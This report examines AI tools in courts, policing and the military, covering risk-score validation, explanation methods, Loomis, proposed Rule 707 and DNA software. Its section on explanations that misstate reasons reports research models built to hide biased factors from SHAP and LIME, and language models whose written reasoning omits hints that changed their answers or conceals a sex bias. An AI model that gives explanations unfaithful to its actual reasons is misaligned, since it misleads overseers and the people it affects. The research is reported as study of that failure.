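- **The date.** California requires an audit of bail tools every three years. New support programmes can lower people's risk, and a tool built on older data will then overestimate it.
- **The subgroups.** Evaluators should report calibration and both error rates for each group, at the cut-off that officials use. Craik and colleagues reported calibration by ethnicity but did not compare false positive rates. Their combined score for serious reoffending predicted a rate of about 1.8% for Black people, whereas the actual rate was 3.2%.
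- **The effect on decisions.** Evaluators should compare decisions made with and without the tool, ideally by choosing at random which cases come with a score. They should also record how often officials override it, in which direction and why.

Error rates are difficult to measure in small groups. To measure a false positive rate of about 40% to within five percentage points, an evaluator needs around 370 people from the group who did not reoffend. The British sexual offence tool appeared to rank men of mixed ethnicity worse than guessing would, but only three of the 153 men had reoffended. A small county may have to combine several years of data or pool data with similar counties, and its report should state which differences between groups it could not have detected.

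The requirement should also cover any form or checklist that officials use to make predictions, whatever its original purpose. British police use a questionnaire called DASH to ask victims of domestic abuse about known risk factors. Its designers did not intend it to predict violence, but officers use it to assign a risk grade that helps determine which victims get specialist support. Kent and colleagues cite a study in which officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance.

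Keeping a tool valid also costs money for as long as it is in use. Durham police stopped using HART in 2021, apparently because of the resources needed to keep refining the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements.

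## What explanation is owed, and to whom?

A useful explanation answers the question that a particular person has to settle, in a form that person has time to use. A defendant with a high risk score needs to know why he got it, and a validation study can't explain that, even if it shows that the tool is right about most people. A soldier acting on an alert and a general approving a new system also need explanations, but not the same one as the defendant.

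### Five people with different questions

| Who is asking | What they need to know | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator with seconds to decide | Can I rely on this output now? | A warning if conditions differ from those tested, and another source to check |
| A commander or chief officer approving use | Where does it work, and how does it fail? | Error rates for each condition and group, with limits on use |
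| An investigator after an accident | What went in, what came out, and would it happen again? | Logs, a saved copy of the software, and reruns with one input changed |
| A judge | What does this score mean, and how much weight should it have? | The event predicted, its probability, and error rates for similar people |
| The accused | Is it right about me, and how can I show that it isn't? | The facts used, how they led to the result, and what would have changed it |

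The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, so a chart of which radar signals mattered most would have been little use. When AI advises an operator, the MOD's directive JSP 936 recommends identifying other sources of information and where they came from. For high-risk products, it says whoever owns the risk of a decision should be able to see how developers built and assured the AI. Neither the operator nor the risk owner necessarily needs the reasons for an individual output.

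An investigator has more time and may well need those reasons, but can rerun the system only if somebody kept the inputs and the exact version of the software. In court, the judge has to weigh a score and the accused has to be able to challenge it. Moore and colleagues argue that defendants and their lawyers need to know what data the AI used, where the data came from and how it reached its recommendation. They also want the system to report when it is less certain, for example because few people in its training data had a similar criminal record.

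### Four ways to explain one score

Suppose a court uses a tool to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again within two years. The tool rates Daniel, a 23-year-old with four earlier arrests on his record, as high risk. Two of those arrests were of another man with the same name.

The simplest way to provide an explanation is to use a model that people can read. Such a model might give two points for being under 25, three for having three or more earlier arrests and two for a missed court date. A score of four or more would count as high risk. Daniel has five points, and his lawyer can work out by hand that correcting the record would leave him with two. The lawyer can also ask why three arrests should count for more than being under 25, which the points alone do not explain.

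Now suppose the tool is a complicated model that simply returns a 65% chance of rearrest. Feature attribution is a way of dividing such a result among the facts that went into it. One popular method, SHAP, calculates how the estimate changes as it includes each fact. To leave a fact out, it substitutes values from other people. For Daniel, the results might be:

| Facts about Daniel included | Estimated chance of rearrest |
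|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| Age only | 40% |
| Arrests only | 45% |
| Both | 65% |

Adding his age first raises the estimate by 10 points, and adding it after his arrests raises it by 20, so SHAP assigns age the average, 15 points. His arrests get 20 points by the same method. Together they account for the 35-point gap between Daniel and the average defendant. With many facts, there are too many combinations to try them all, so the software usually tries a sample. Another method, LIME, creates thousands of slightly altered versions of Daniel's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results.

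The attribution does not show that removing two arrests would cut Daniel's estimate by 20 points, though his lawyer might read it that way. A counterfactual would show the effect of removing them, because it reruns the model with an input changed. If the estimate falls to 42% with two arrests instead of four, and high risk starts at 50%, the mistake in his record caused the high-risk label.

Counterfactuals are less useful as advice. Daniel cannot become older or undo an arrest. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that racial profiling can influence prior arrests, so behaving differently may not lower this part of a person's score.

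The last route is to disclose the code, training data and test results. An expert could use them to find a programming error, or to discover that the tool works badly for men in their twenties. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) describes how a judge ordered the release of the code for New York City's DNA-analysis software, after which concerns about its accuracy came to light and the software was later dropped. But the code of a large neural network may not help Daniel's lawyer much, and it would not reveal that two arrests are not his. Moore and colleagues therefore consider publishing code insufficient and generally unnecessary. They ask for independent tests and a description of the system's logic that the people affected can follow.

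### Explanations that misstate the reasons

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader, and faithful if it reflects what drove the output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in law can look principled while hiding biased or arbitrary patterns. Asking lawyers whether an explanation makes sense tests only its plausibility. One way to test faithfulness is to withhold the facts identified as important in the explanation and measure how much the output changes.

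Attributions can depend on routine choices about how to prepare the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important factor. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 bands, age fell to fifth, although the model and its prediction stayed the same. A company accused of age discrimination could therefore pick the version that makes age look less important.

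Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran a similar experiment on 120 people and measured how much the explanations varied when nothing had changed. Depending on how age was banded, between 45% and 94% of people had a large shift in the SHAP value for age without any change in their predicted class. Part of the shift arises because banding changes the age the model receives. LIME's explanations varied more from one run to the next. But the order of importance hardly changed, which suggests that rankings can be steadier than the numbers behind them. Hwang and colleagues found much larger changes in rank, so a court could not assume that the ranking is reliable either.

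A dishonest developer can do more damage by building a model that discriminates against real people but appears fair on the artificial cases SHAP and LIME use to test it. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) built such models, which secretly used race to predict reoffending or gender to decide on loans. In all but one of ten experiments, SHAP and LIME identified the hidden factor as the most important one for no more than 5% of people. The researchers' own method, which learns from the model's outputs on real cases, did so more than 89% of the time. However, the models were designed to fool SHAP and LIME, and a developer might find a way to fool the new method too. The experiments show that such deception is possible but provide no evidence that any supplier has tried it.

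Outsiders who cannot query a secret tool sometimes build an imitation and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues tried this with Amazon's product rankings. Several imitations were similarly accurate (69% to 72%), but the SHAP explanations of them differed. A supplier could dismiss such an audit by saying it explained the wrong model.

Language models can write out their reasons in plain English, which makes the reasons easier to read, but they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark favouring one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own tests of 12 openly available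 models found rates from 40% to 90%. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87% of the models' working notes but only 29% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually miss them. Three ways of classifying the same cases also gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. If an observer predicts correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors. With other language models as observers, 18 models' explanations of their own behaviour removed between 11% and 37% of errors. These explanations also did better than ones written by other, sometimes stronger, models.

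Even so, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A reader of the first explanation alone would have no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

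These models are no longer the newest, and they were tested on exam questions and car dilemmas, so the results may not carry over to police work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. For now, an investigator can treat a model's stated reasons as leads to check, but should not present them as proof of why it produced an output.

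### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis was accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool described earlier, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement followed by five under supervision.

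Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), before the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, he argued that using the score had violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, in three ways. He said he could not check the score's accuracy because its maker, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. He also said that the score violated his right to an individual sentence because it described a group, and that it took his sex into account.

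The court rejected all three claims. On secrecy, it noted that Loomis had seen the score and a list of the 21 questions and answers behind it, mostly about his criminal record, and could have corrected any mistakes. The judge had seen the same report, so he had not relied on information withheld from the defence. On group data, the court held that a judge could consider the score as long as it was not the deciding factor. It accepted that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex.

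But the court restricted how judges may use the tool. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has withheld how the tool weighs each factor, citing trade secrecy.
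- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares people with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs regular updating.
- Its developers intended it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The court's answer on secrecy would only partly help Daniel. He could point out that two arrests were not his, but without the formula he could not show how much they had raised his score. Giving the judge the same report does not solve this, because the judge would not know either. The warnings have a similar weakness, since a judge who reads them learns that a score may be wrong but not by how much or in which direction.

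The ruling also makes a score hard to challenge on appeal. After Loomis objected to the use of COMPAS, the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without it, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. If that is true, the score neither harmed Loomis nor contributed to the decision.

Two of the justices who agreed with the result had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

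### Trade secrets

Suppliers have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a competitor could copy a published formula. R Street's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* summarises the case against disclosure rules made by Levey and Hagemann. They argue that the rules would weaken intellectual property and competition, and would achieve little because advanced machine learning is opaque even to people who can read the code.

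Opacity is a reasonable objection to relying on code alone, but it does not justify withholding test results or the weights of a simple formula, which people can understand. Moore and colleagues accept secret systems for recommending films, but not for justice, and suggest that governments write transparency into their contracts. Suppliers would then know the terms before deciding whether to sell. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that legislators will act and proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers inside companies.

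### Should courts and police stop using opaque models?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Garrett and Rudin later applied this to criminal justice. Together with the point about contesting evidence made by Moore and colleagues, the argument runs as follows:

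1. The state should not take away people's liberty on the basis of evidence they cannot contest.
2. To contest a score, a person has to be able to see how it follows from the facts. Criminal justice data contain many errors, and lawyers cannot tell which ones matter if they cannot follow the calculation.
3. Explanations added afterwards do not solve this, because they may be unfaithful.
4. Readable models can be at least as accurate, so insisting on them costs nothing in accuracy.
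5. Governments should therefore use readable models in criminal cases unless they have strong evidence for an exception.

The claim about accuracy is most convincing for risk scores. Justice Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS. The claim is harder to accept for facial recognition, where the software compares long lists of numbers that have no everyday meaning. If a readable face-matching system made more mistakes than an opaque one, banning the opaque one would lead police to more innocent people.

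Defenders of opaque models reply that proven accuracy matters more than insight into how a model works. New York's highest court took a similar view of DNA software in 2022, saying that strong evidence of reliability should temper concerns about secrecy. Suppose an opaque tool misjudges 20 defendants in 100 and a readable one misjudges 25. Choosing the readable tool would mean five more mistakes, and seeing the formula might not comfort the people affected much. Judges' own reasoning is also partly hidden, even from themselves.

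The figure of 20 in 100 may be accurate, but Daniel cannot use it to contest his own result, because he has no way to find out whether he is one of the 20. If lawyers could use the readable formula to find and correct eight of its 25 mistakes, 17 would remain, fewer than with the opaque tool. A fair comparison would therefore count the mistakes left after people have had a chance to challenge them. Standard validation studies do not measure this, because they score the tool's output before anyone has challenged it.

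Even a readable model would give Daniel the same points as every other young man with the same number of arrests. It therefore cannot replace the part of the hearing that Moore and colleagues want, in which judges hear facts that the tool leaves out, such as something that makes a defendant less dangerous than others with a similar record.

### Why armed forces settle for less

Under JSP 936, people should understand an AI system well enough for their own role. If security or a supplier's intellectual property prevents full disclosure, the project team should find another way to give people that understanding. Where nobody can explain an individual output, the directive relies on testing.

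The argument that accuracy matters more than insight into how a system works is easier to defend for an army choosing a vehicle detector than for a court sentencing Loomis. The army has to judge how the detector performs over thousands of images, and an operator can often check a flag against another source. People in a bus wrongly flagged as a military vehicle have a strong interest in the detector's error rate, but an explanation of the output would reach them too late for them to contest it.

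The argument is weaker when military software singles out a person, for example by using phone records to flag someone as a likely fighter. As with Daniel, the result might depend on somebody else's record, and the person flagged may be the only one who knows. Warning him would defeat the purpose of the operation. A force could instead give an officer access to the underlying records and the job of arguing that the system has flagged the wrong person.

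JSP 936 requires clearly signposted routes to redress where AI may affect people's well-being. But the published version refers readers to an internal policy for the details, so a civilian harmed abroad cannot use the published version to find out where to complain.

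## When should a court accept evidence produced by a machine?

A court has good reason to accept a machine's output if the party offering it shows that the system works reliably on similar cases, and the other side has had a fair chance to look for mistakes. Neither US federal law nor English law consistently requires this. In US federal courts, a party may be able to avoid the reliability test for expert testimony by offering the output without an expert witness. In England and Wales, the courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

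### What can replace cross-examination?

Lawyers test a human witness by asking questions in front of the judge and jury. A woman who picked a man out of a line-up might admit that the street was dark or that she had already seen his picture in the news. Nobody can question a facial recognition program this way. It has no motive to lie, but its code or training data may contain faults. The technician who ran the search can tell the court which picture she uploaded and which names came back, but probably not why the software ranked one face above another.

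The hearsay rule keeps out many statements made outside court because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. American federal rules define hearsay as a statement by a person, so a machine's output is generally not hearsay. Defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert can violate this right by passing on an absent analyst's findings to the jury. But lower courts have mostly held that data a machine generates by itself are not statements by a witness.

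The other side therefore has to test the machine in different ways. Before the trial, its expert can study the validation tests and records of known faults. If the expert can run the software, they can crop the photograph slightly and repeat the search to see whether the result changes, much as a lawyer might ask a witness the same question twice. At trial, lawyers might show that the system has given inconsistent results or that other evidence contradicts it, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the American federal rules. The judge can also warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Most of these methods require access to the system and money for an expert, and many defendants have neither.

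### The gap in the American rules

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for expert witnesses. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

- will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

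The last requirement matters for AI because it covers sound methods used outside their operating conditions, such as face-matching software tested only on clear photographs and then used on a blurred still.

Rule 702 covers an expert's reliance on an AI system, but it does not clearly apply when the output comes from a technician who, in the committee's words, merely "pressed the button". A party may not need a witness, because Rule 902(13) allows a certificate to establish that a record came from an electronic process. The certificate shows that the record is authentic, meaning that it is what the party says it is, but a faulty program can also produce an authentic record.

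Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the committee an example involving Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may not need expert testimony. If police then feed the data into an AI tool that infers relationships between people, the tool is doing an analyst's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee that a judge today could admit the tool's inferences through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

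### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

The committee held two public hearings and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought that "machine-generated" covered too much and that the exemption was vague. They also disagreed about whether a party should ever be able to prove an AI system's reliability without an expert.

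On 7 May 2026 the committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and another also required one at trial. Members preferred the third, which would work as follows:

- The party offering the AI output would have to meet the same four requirements, now written out in Rule 707 itself.
- It would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
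- It would have to give the other side reasonable notice, so that they had a fair opportunity to respond.
- The rule would not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.
- "Artificial intelligence" would mean a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The wording comes from a 2020 Act of Congress.

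Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not proved the system reliable. An expert might overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate. Under the draft, good test results can therefore partly substitute for an explanation, provided the test conditions were similar to those of the case.

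With its narrower definition, the revised rule might not cover a system like Horizon, because an accounting program that adds up transactions does not obviously make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

The committee decided not to seek public comment on the revised draft yet. It planned to discuss the draft with AI specialists and trial lawyers in the autumn, and a symposium was scheduled for October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. No rule will take effect soon. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said in May that a related draft on faked evidence could not take effect before December 2028 even if published that summer, and that waiting would add another year.

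### Do the courts need a new rule?

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens also said that federal defenders already see this.

The Justice Department would prefer to have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, argued that the problem has not yet arisen and that judges can already require experts under their general power to control how parties present evidence. She also worried that the rule would cover accepted technologies that combine AI with other software. The department brings federal prosecutions, so it would often have to meet the new requirements, while the defenders' clients would benefit from them.

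Some evidence supports the view that the problem is still rare. A witness whose testimony appears in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) searched the case law in January 2026 and found no example of anyone offering a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. However, most federal defendants plead guilty, and judges often admit evidence without a written decision. A search for generative AI also would not necessarily find facial recognition cases. The defenders could be seeing a real problem that such a search misses.

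Some opponents consider the rule too weak. *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, supports the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but argues that the published text would let more of it in. A rule about offering AI evidence without an expert could suggest to lawyers that they don't need one. The revised draft partly addresses this by ordinarily requiring an expert, but that expert may only have to satisfy the judge before the trial. Lawyers for Civil Justice asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether a jury can meaningfully test the evidence if no expert is available for cross-examination.

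The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed an alternative, which is to treat a machine's assertion as hearsay, like an absent person's. Courts would exclude it unless the party offering it could show that an exception applied or call a witness to answer for the conclusion, which would give the other side someone to cross-examine. The committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit because it is meant to bring the speaker to court for questioning, which is impossible with an AI process. A hearsay rule could also exclude evidence from a well-tested system because no witness was available, or admit evidence from a bad one because a witness was willing to endorse it. Rule 707 addresses the system's reliability more directly, but it gives the jury less opportunity to hear that reliability challenged.

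### When the evidence may be fake

AI can also fabricate a recording, and American courts apply a low standard when deciding whether a recording is genuine. A witness's testimony that she recognises the people in a video is usually enough for the jury to see it. A convincing deepfake would pass this test because the witness would recognise the people in it too.

The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such cases. The party challenging a recording would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. Shapiro asked how anyone could make the initial showing if deepfakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, suggested looking at other signs, such as the device the file came from. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns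 Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned of the difficulty courts may face.

Few federal judges have had to decide the question so far. In one survey, 15 of the 931 respondents had dealt with a deepfake challenge, though 55% of the judges invited did not respond. One respondent described a defendant who admitted fabricating audiovisual evidence that had led to another person's indictment, so a successful fake may not be challenged in time.

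### The English presumption

England once required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in a criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which set this rule, also required them to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. A responsible person could usually sign a certificate confirming both points. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could give the evidence herself.

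In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that most computer errors were either easy to spot or caused by data-entry mistakes, which the section did little to catch. As systems grew more complex, it also became harder to certify honestly that they were working. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the change took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was introducing Horizon.

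The courts then returned to an older presumption that mechanical instruments were in working order unless evidence showed otherwise. This is sensible for a clock or a speedometer, which has few ways to fail and is easy to check against another. Complex software can process millions of transactions correctly and fail on an unusual one, and its user may see no sign of the error. Contrary evidence can rebut the presumption but, as the sub-postmasters found, the organisation that runs the system usually holds that evidence.

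English law is stricter about the data people put into a machine than about the machine itself. If a machine's output depends on information supplied by a person, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires proof that the information was accurate. The same section preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated. A prosecutor may therefore have to prove that a clerk typed in the right figures but not that the program added them up correctly.

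Restoring section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters, because someone at the Post Office or Fujitsu could have signed the certificate. The sub-postmasters needed the records of Horizon's faults. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Bev Littlewood, whose work on the limits of testing is discussed earlier, recommended disclosure in two stages. The party relying on a system would first disclose its error reports, audits and records of known defects. If these raised real doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence.

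The government's call for evidence on the presumption ran from January to April 2025. It is hard to design a rule that would have exposed Horizon's faults without requiring an expert for every text message. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement led from Northumbria University, has proposed a three-tier approach, which would allow the burden of proof to rise with the risk. A court could accept the time stamp on a till receipt with little formality but require validation results and fault records for software that infers who committed a crime. Someone would still have to assign each system to a tier, and prosecutors would have an incentive to choose the least demanding one.

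### How software interprets a DNA mixture

DNA mixture software, also called probabilistic genotyping software, shows what testing a machine's evidence involves. A gun or a door handle may carry traces of DNA from several people. Laboratories examine about 20 places in the DNA where people differ. At each place a person has two variants, one from each parent, and in a mixture it may be unclear which variants belong to whom.

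The software reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is under two explanations:

LR = P(evidence if the suspect contributed) / P(evidence if an unrelated stranger contributed instead)

Suppose a stain contains DNA from the victim and one other person. At one place the victim has variants A and B, and the stain shows A, B and C. The suspect has two copies of C. If he contributed, and every variant shows up in the test, the laboratory would be certain to see A, B and C. If a stranger contributed, that person must have two copies of C, or one C with an A or a B. If each variant makes up 10% of the copies in the population, the probability of this is

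0.1² + (2 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.05

The likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. If four other independent places give the same ratio, the combined figure is 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

This does not mean there is only a one-in-3.2-million chance that the DNA came from someone else. If nothing else pointed to the suspect, and any of 3.2 million other people could equally have left the DNA, there would be a 50% chance that it was his. As with facial recognition, what a match means depends on how many other people it could be. Even if the DNA is his, he may have left it innocently.

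In real samples, some variants fail to appear when there is little DNA, and contamination can add stray ones. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix try large numbers of possible combinations and give more weight to those that fit the measurements better. Their results depend on assumptions about how many people contributed and how often variants go missing. In a New York murder case in 2016, the STRmix result implicated the defendant, Oral Hillary, while the TrueAllele result did not. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation of the program.

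### How laboratories validate it

To validate a program that calculates likelihood ratios for DNA mixtures, scientists mix DNA from known people and check how the program scores contributors and non-contributors. They know who is in each mixture, but they have no correct likelihood ratio to compare with the program's, because the ratio depends on the statistical model used.

Testers can check whether large likelihood ratios are rare enough for people who did not contribute. A ratio of at least 1,000 means that the evidence is at least 1,000 times as probable if the person contributed as if they did not. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, such ratios should occur in at most one in 1,000 comparisons with unrelated non-contributors. If they occur more often, the program overstates the strength of the evidence.

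By the calculation used earlier for military systems, about 3,000 independent comparisons without such a result would show a rate below one in 1,000. A ratio of a million would require about three million comparisons. A computer can generate that many artificial DNA profiles, but comparing them all with the same 50 mixtures provides little evidence of how the program handles other mixtures.

The tested mixtures also need to resemble the one in the case. In 2016 the US president's science advisers found that published studies supported these methods for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. A prosecutor with a faint four-person mixture could not rely on those studies alone. More recent tests may cover harder samples, but the court should ask whether the amount of DNA and number of people in them were similar to those in the case.

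### Why a New Jersey court ordered access to the source code

Prosecutors accused Corey Pickett of a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, linked him to DNA on items that police had recovered, and the prosecution called Mark Perlin, a founder of the company, as a witness. The defence asked to have its own experts examine the program's source code. It wanted to challenge TrueAllele at a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted its methods as reliable, the test New Jersey then used in criminal cases.

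Cybergenetics treated the code as a trade secret. It offered an inspection under strict conditions, which included a limit to handwritten notes and liability of $1 million if the material leaked. It also argued that reading the code was unnecessary because studies had already validated the program. Reading the roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take a person about eight and a half years. The trial judge refused the defence's request.

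In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a specific need may examine the code of novel DNA software, along with records of its design, testing, bugs and changes, under a court order that protects the company's secrets. The judges reasoned that programmers can implement a sound scientific method incorrectly. Other DNA programs had contained coding errors, and people connected with Cybergenetics had worked on many of the studies supporting TrueAllele. The court did not find TrueAllele unreliable.

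The defence could cross-examine Perlin, who knew the program as well as anyone, but without the code its lawyers had little basis for questioning his account of how the program worked. Requiring an expert, as the revised Rule 707 ordinarily would, may therefore achieve little unless the defence also gets the material it needs to challenge that expert.

By contrast, New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele without disclosure of its code in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). Validation measures how the whole program performs, which reading its code cannot do, but a few hundred test mixtures may never trigger a fault that affects only an unusual combination of variants. A reviewer might notice such a fault in the code. A reviewer with access to the code of the DNA program that New York City later dropped found that the program left some data out of its calculations without notifying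 the user. The records ordered in *Pickett* could help experts decide which parts of the code to read first, so they would not need eight years to review it.

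## Who answers when the system is wrong, and can a human check carry that responsibility?

Examining a program's code can help show why it failed, but not who should answer for the failure. After a mistaken strike or arrest, the person who approved the system's output is usually easy to identify. The people who could most easily have prevented the error are often further away, in a company, a procurement office or a headquarters. A human check can carry responsibility only if the checker has time, independent information, skill and authority, and knows how often the system is wrong.

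### Causing harm, answering for it, liability and prevention

Suppose software on a drone flags a bus as a missile launcher. An operator confirms the flag, and a commander orders a strike that kills the passengers. Or suppose a police face search returns a man who looks like the thief. An analyst reports him as a possible match, and the detective in charge arrests him, as happened to Robert Williams.

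People who ask who is "responsible" may want to know who helped to cause the harm, who has a duty to explain it and put it right, who is legally liable, or who could have prevented it. The answers often differ. Many people could have prevented these two errors:

| Role | Strike on the bus | Arrest of the wrong man |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the software on more buses | Make the software reject very poor images |
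| Buyer | Require tests in cities | Require tests on blurred pictures |
| Approving officer | Limit the drone to terrain it was tested on | Ban searches below a set image quality |
| Operator | Ask for a second picture | Report that no candidate is reliable |
| Commander, or detective in charge | Demand another source before the strike | Check where the man was that day |

Everyone in the table helped cause the harm, but not all of them have to answer for it. The operator and the commander answer to their superiors, and so does the approving officer if the organisation has named one, as Britain's JSP 936 requires. The developer answers mainly to the buyer, under a contract that the passengers' families will probably never see.

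Even fewer people are legally liable. Attacking civilians is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court only if the attack is intentional, so an honest mistake usually does not count. A commander can be liable for failing to prevent a subordinate's crime, but that rule does not apply if the operator committed no crime. American suppliers can often avoid liability for a design defect under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. Courts may find this test hard to apply to machine learning, where much of the specification exists only as training examples.

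After a wrongful arrest, the public body usually pays, as Detroit did in Williams's case. American police officers have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Katyal points out that courts often deny defendants access to source code, so an accused person may never learn whether the developer made a mistake.

In both cases, nobody has all the relevant information. The developer knows the software's weaknesses but not how people are using it today. The approving officer can restrict its use but may never hear about the errors. The operator knows about the particular bus or suspect but cannot know that the training pictures included few buses.

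### Can a machine cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it well enough.
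2. A learning system's behaviour depends on its data and circumstances, so neither its developers nor its operators can fully predict or control it.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for the harm it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because punishing it would be meaningless.
5. So nobody is responsible.
6. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths of civilians.
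7. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Matthias stops at the fifth step, which leaves society to either give up these machines or accept the gap. Sparrow adds the last two steps. He was writing about weapons that choose their own targets, which are more independent than the drone in the example.

The third step does not follow from the second. Nobody can predict which bus the software will mistake for a launcher, but engineers can measure how often it makes such mistakes. If it wrongly flags one bus in 100 in tests, the officer who approves it can expect a similar rate in use. An officer who approves it without asking for that figure is taking an unknown risk with other people's lives. Because the officer controls the decision to field the system, he or she is to blame for making it without adequate evidence, even before the first mistake. Similarly, a driver who never checks her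 brakes cannot excuse a crash by saying she did not know they would fail that day.

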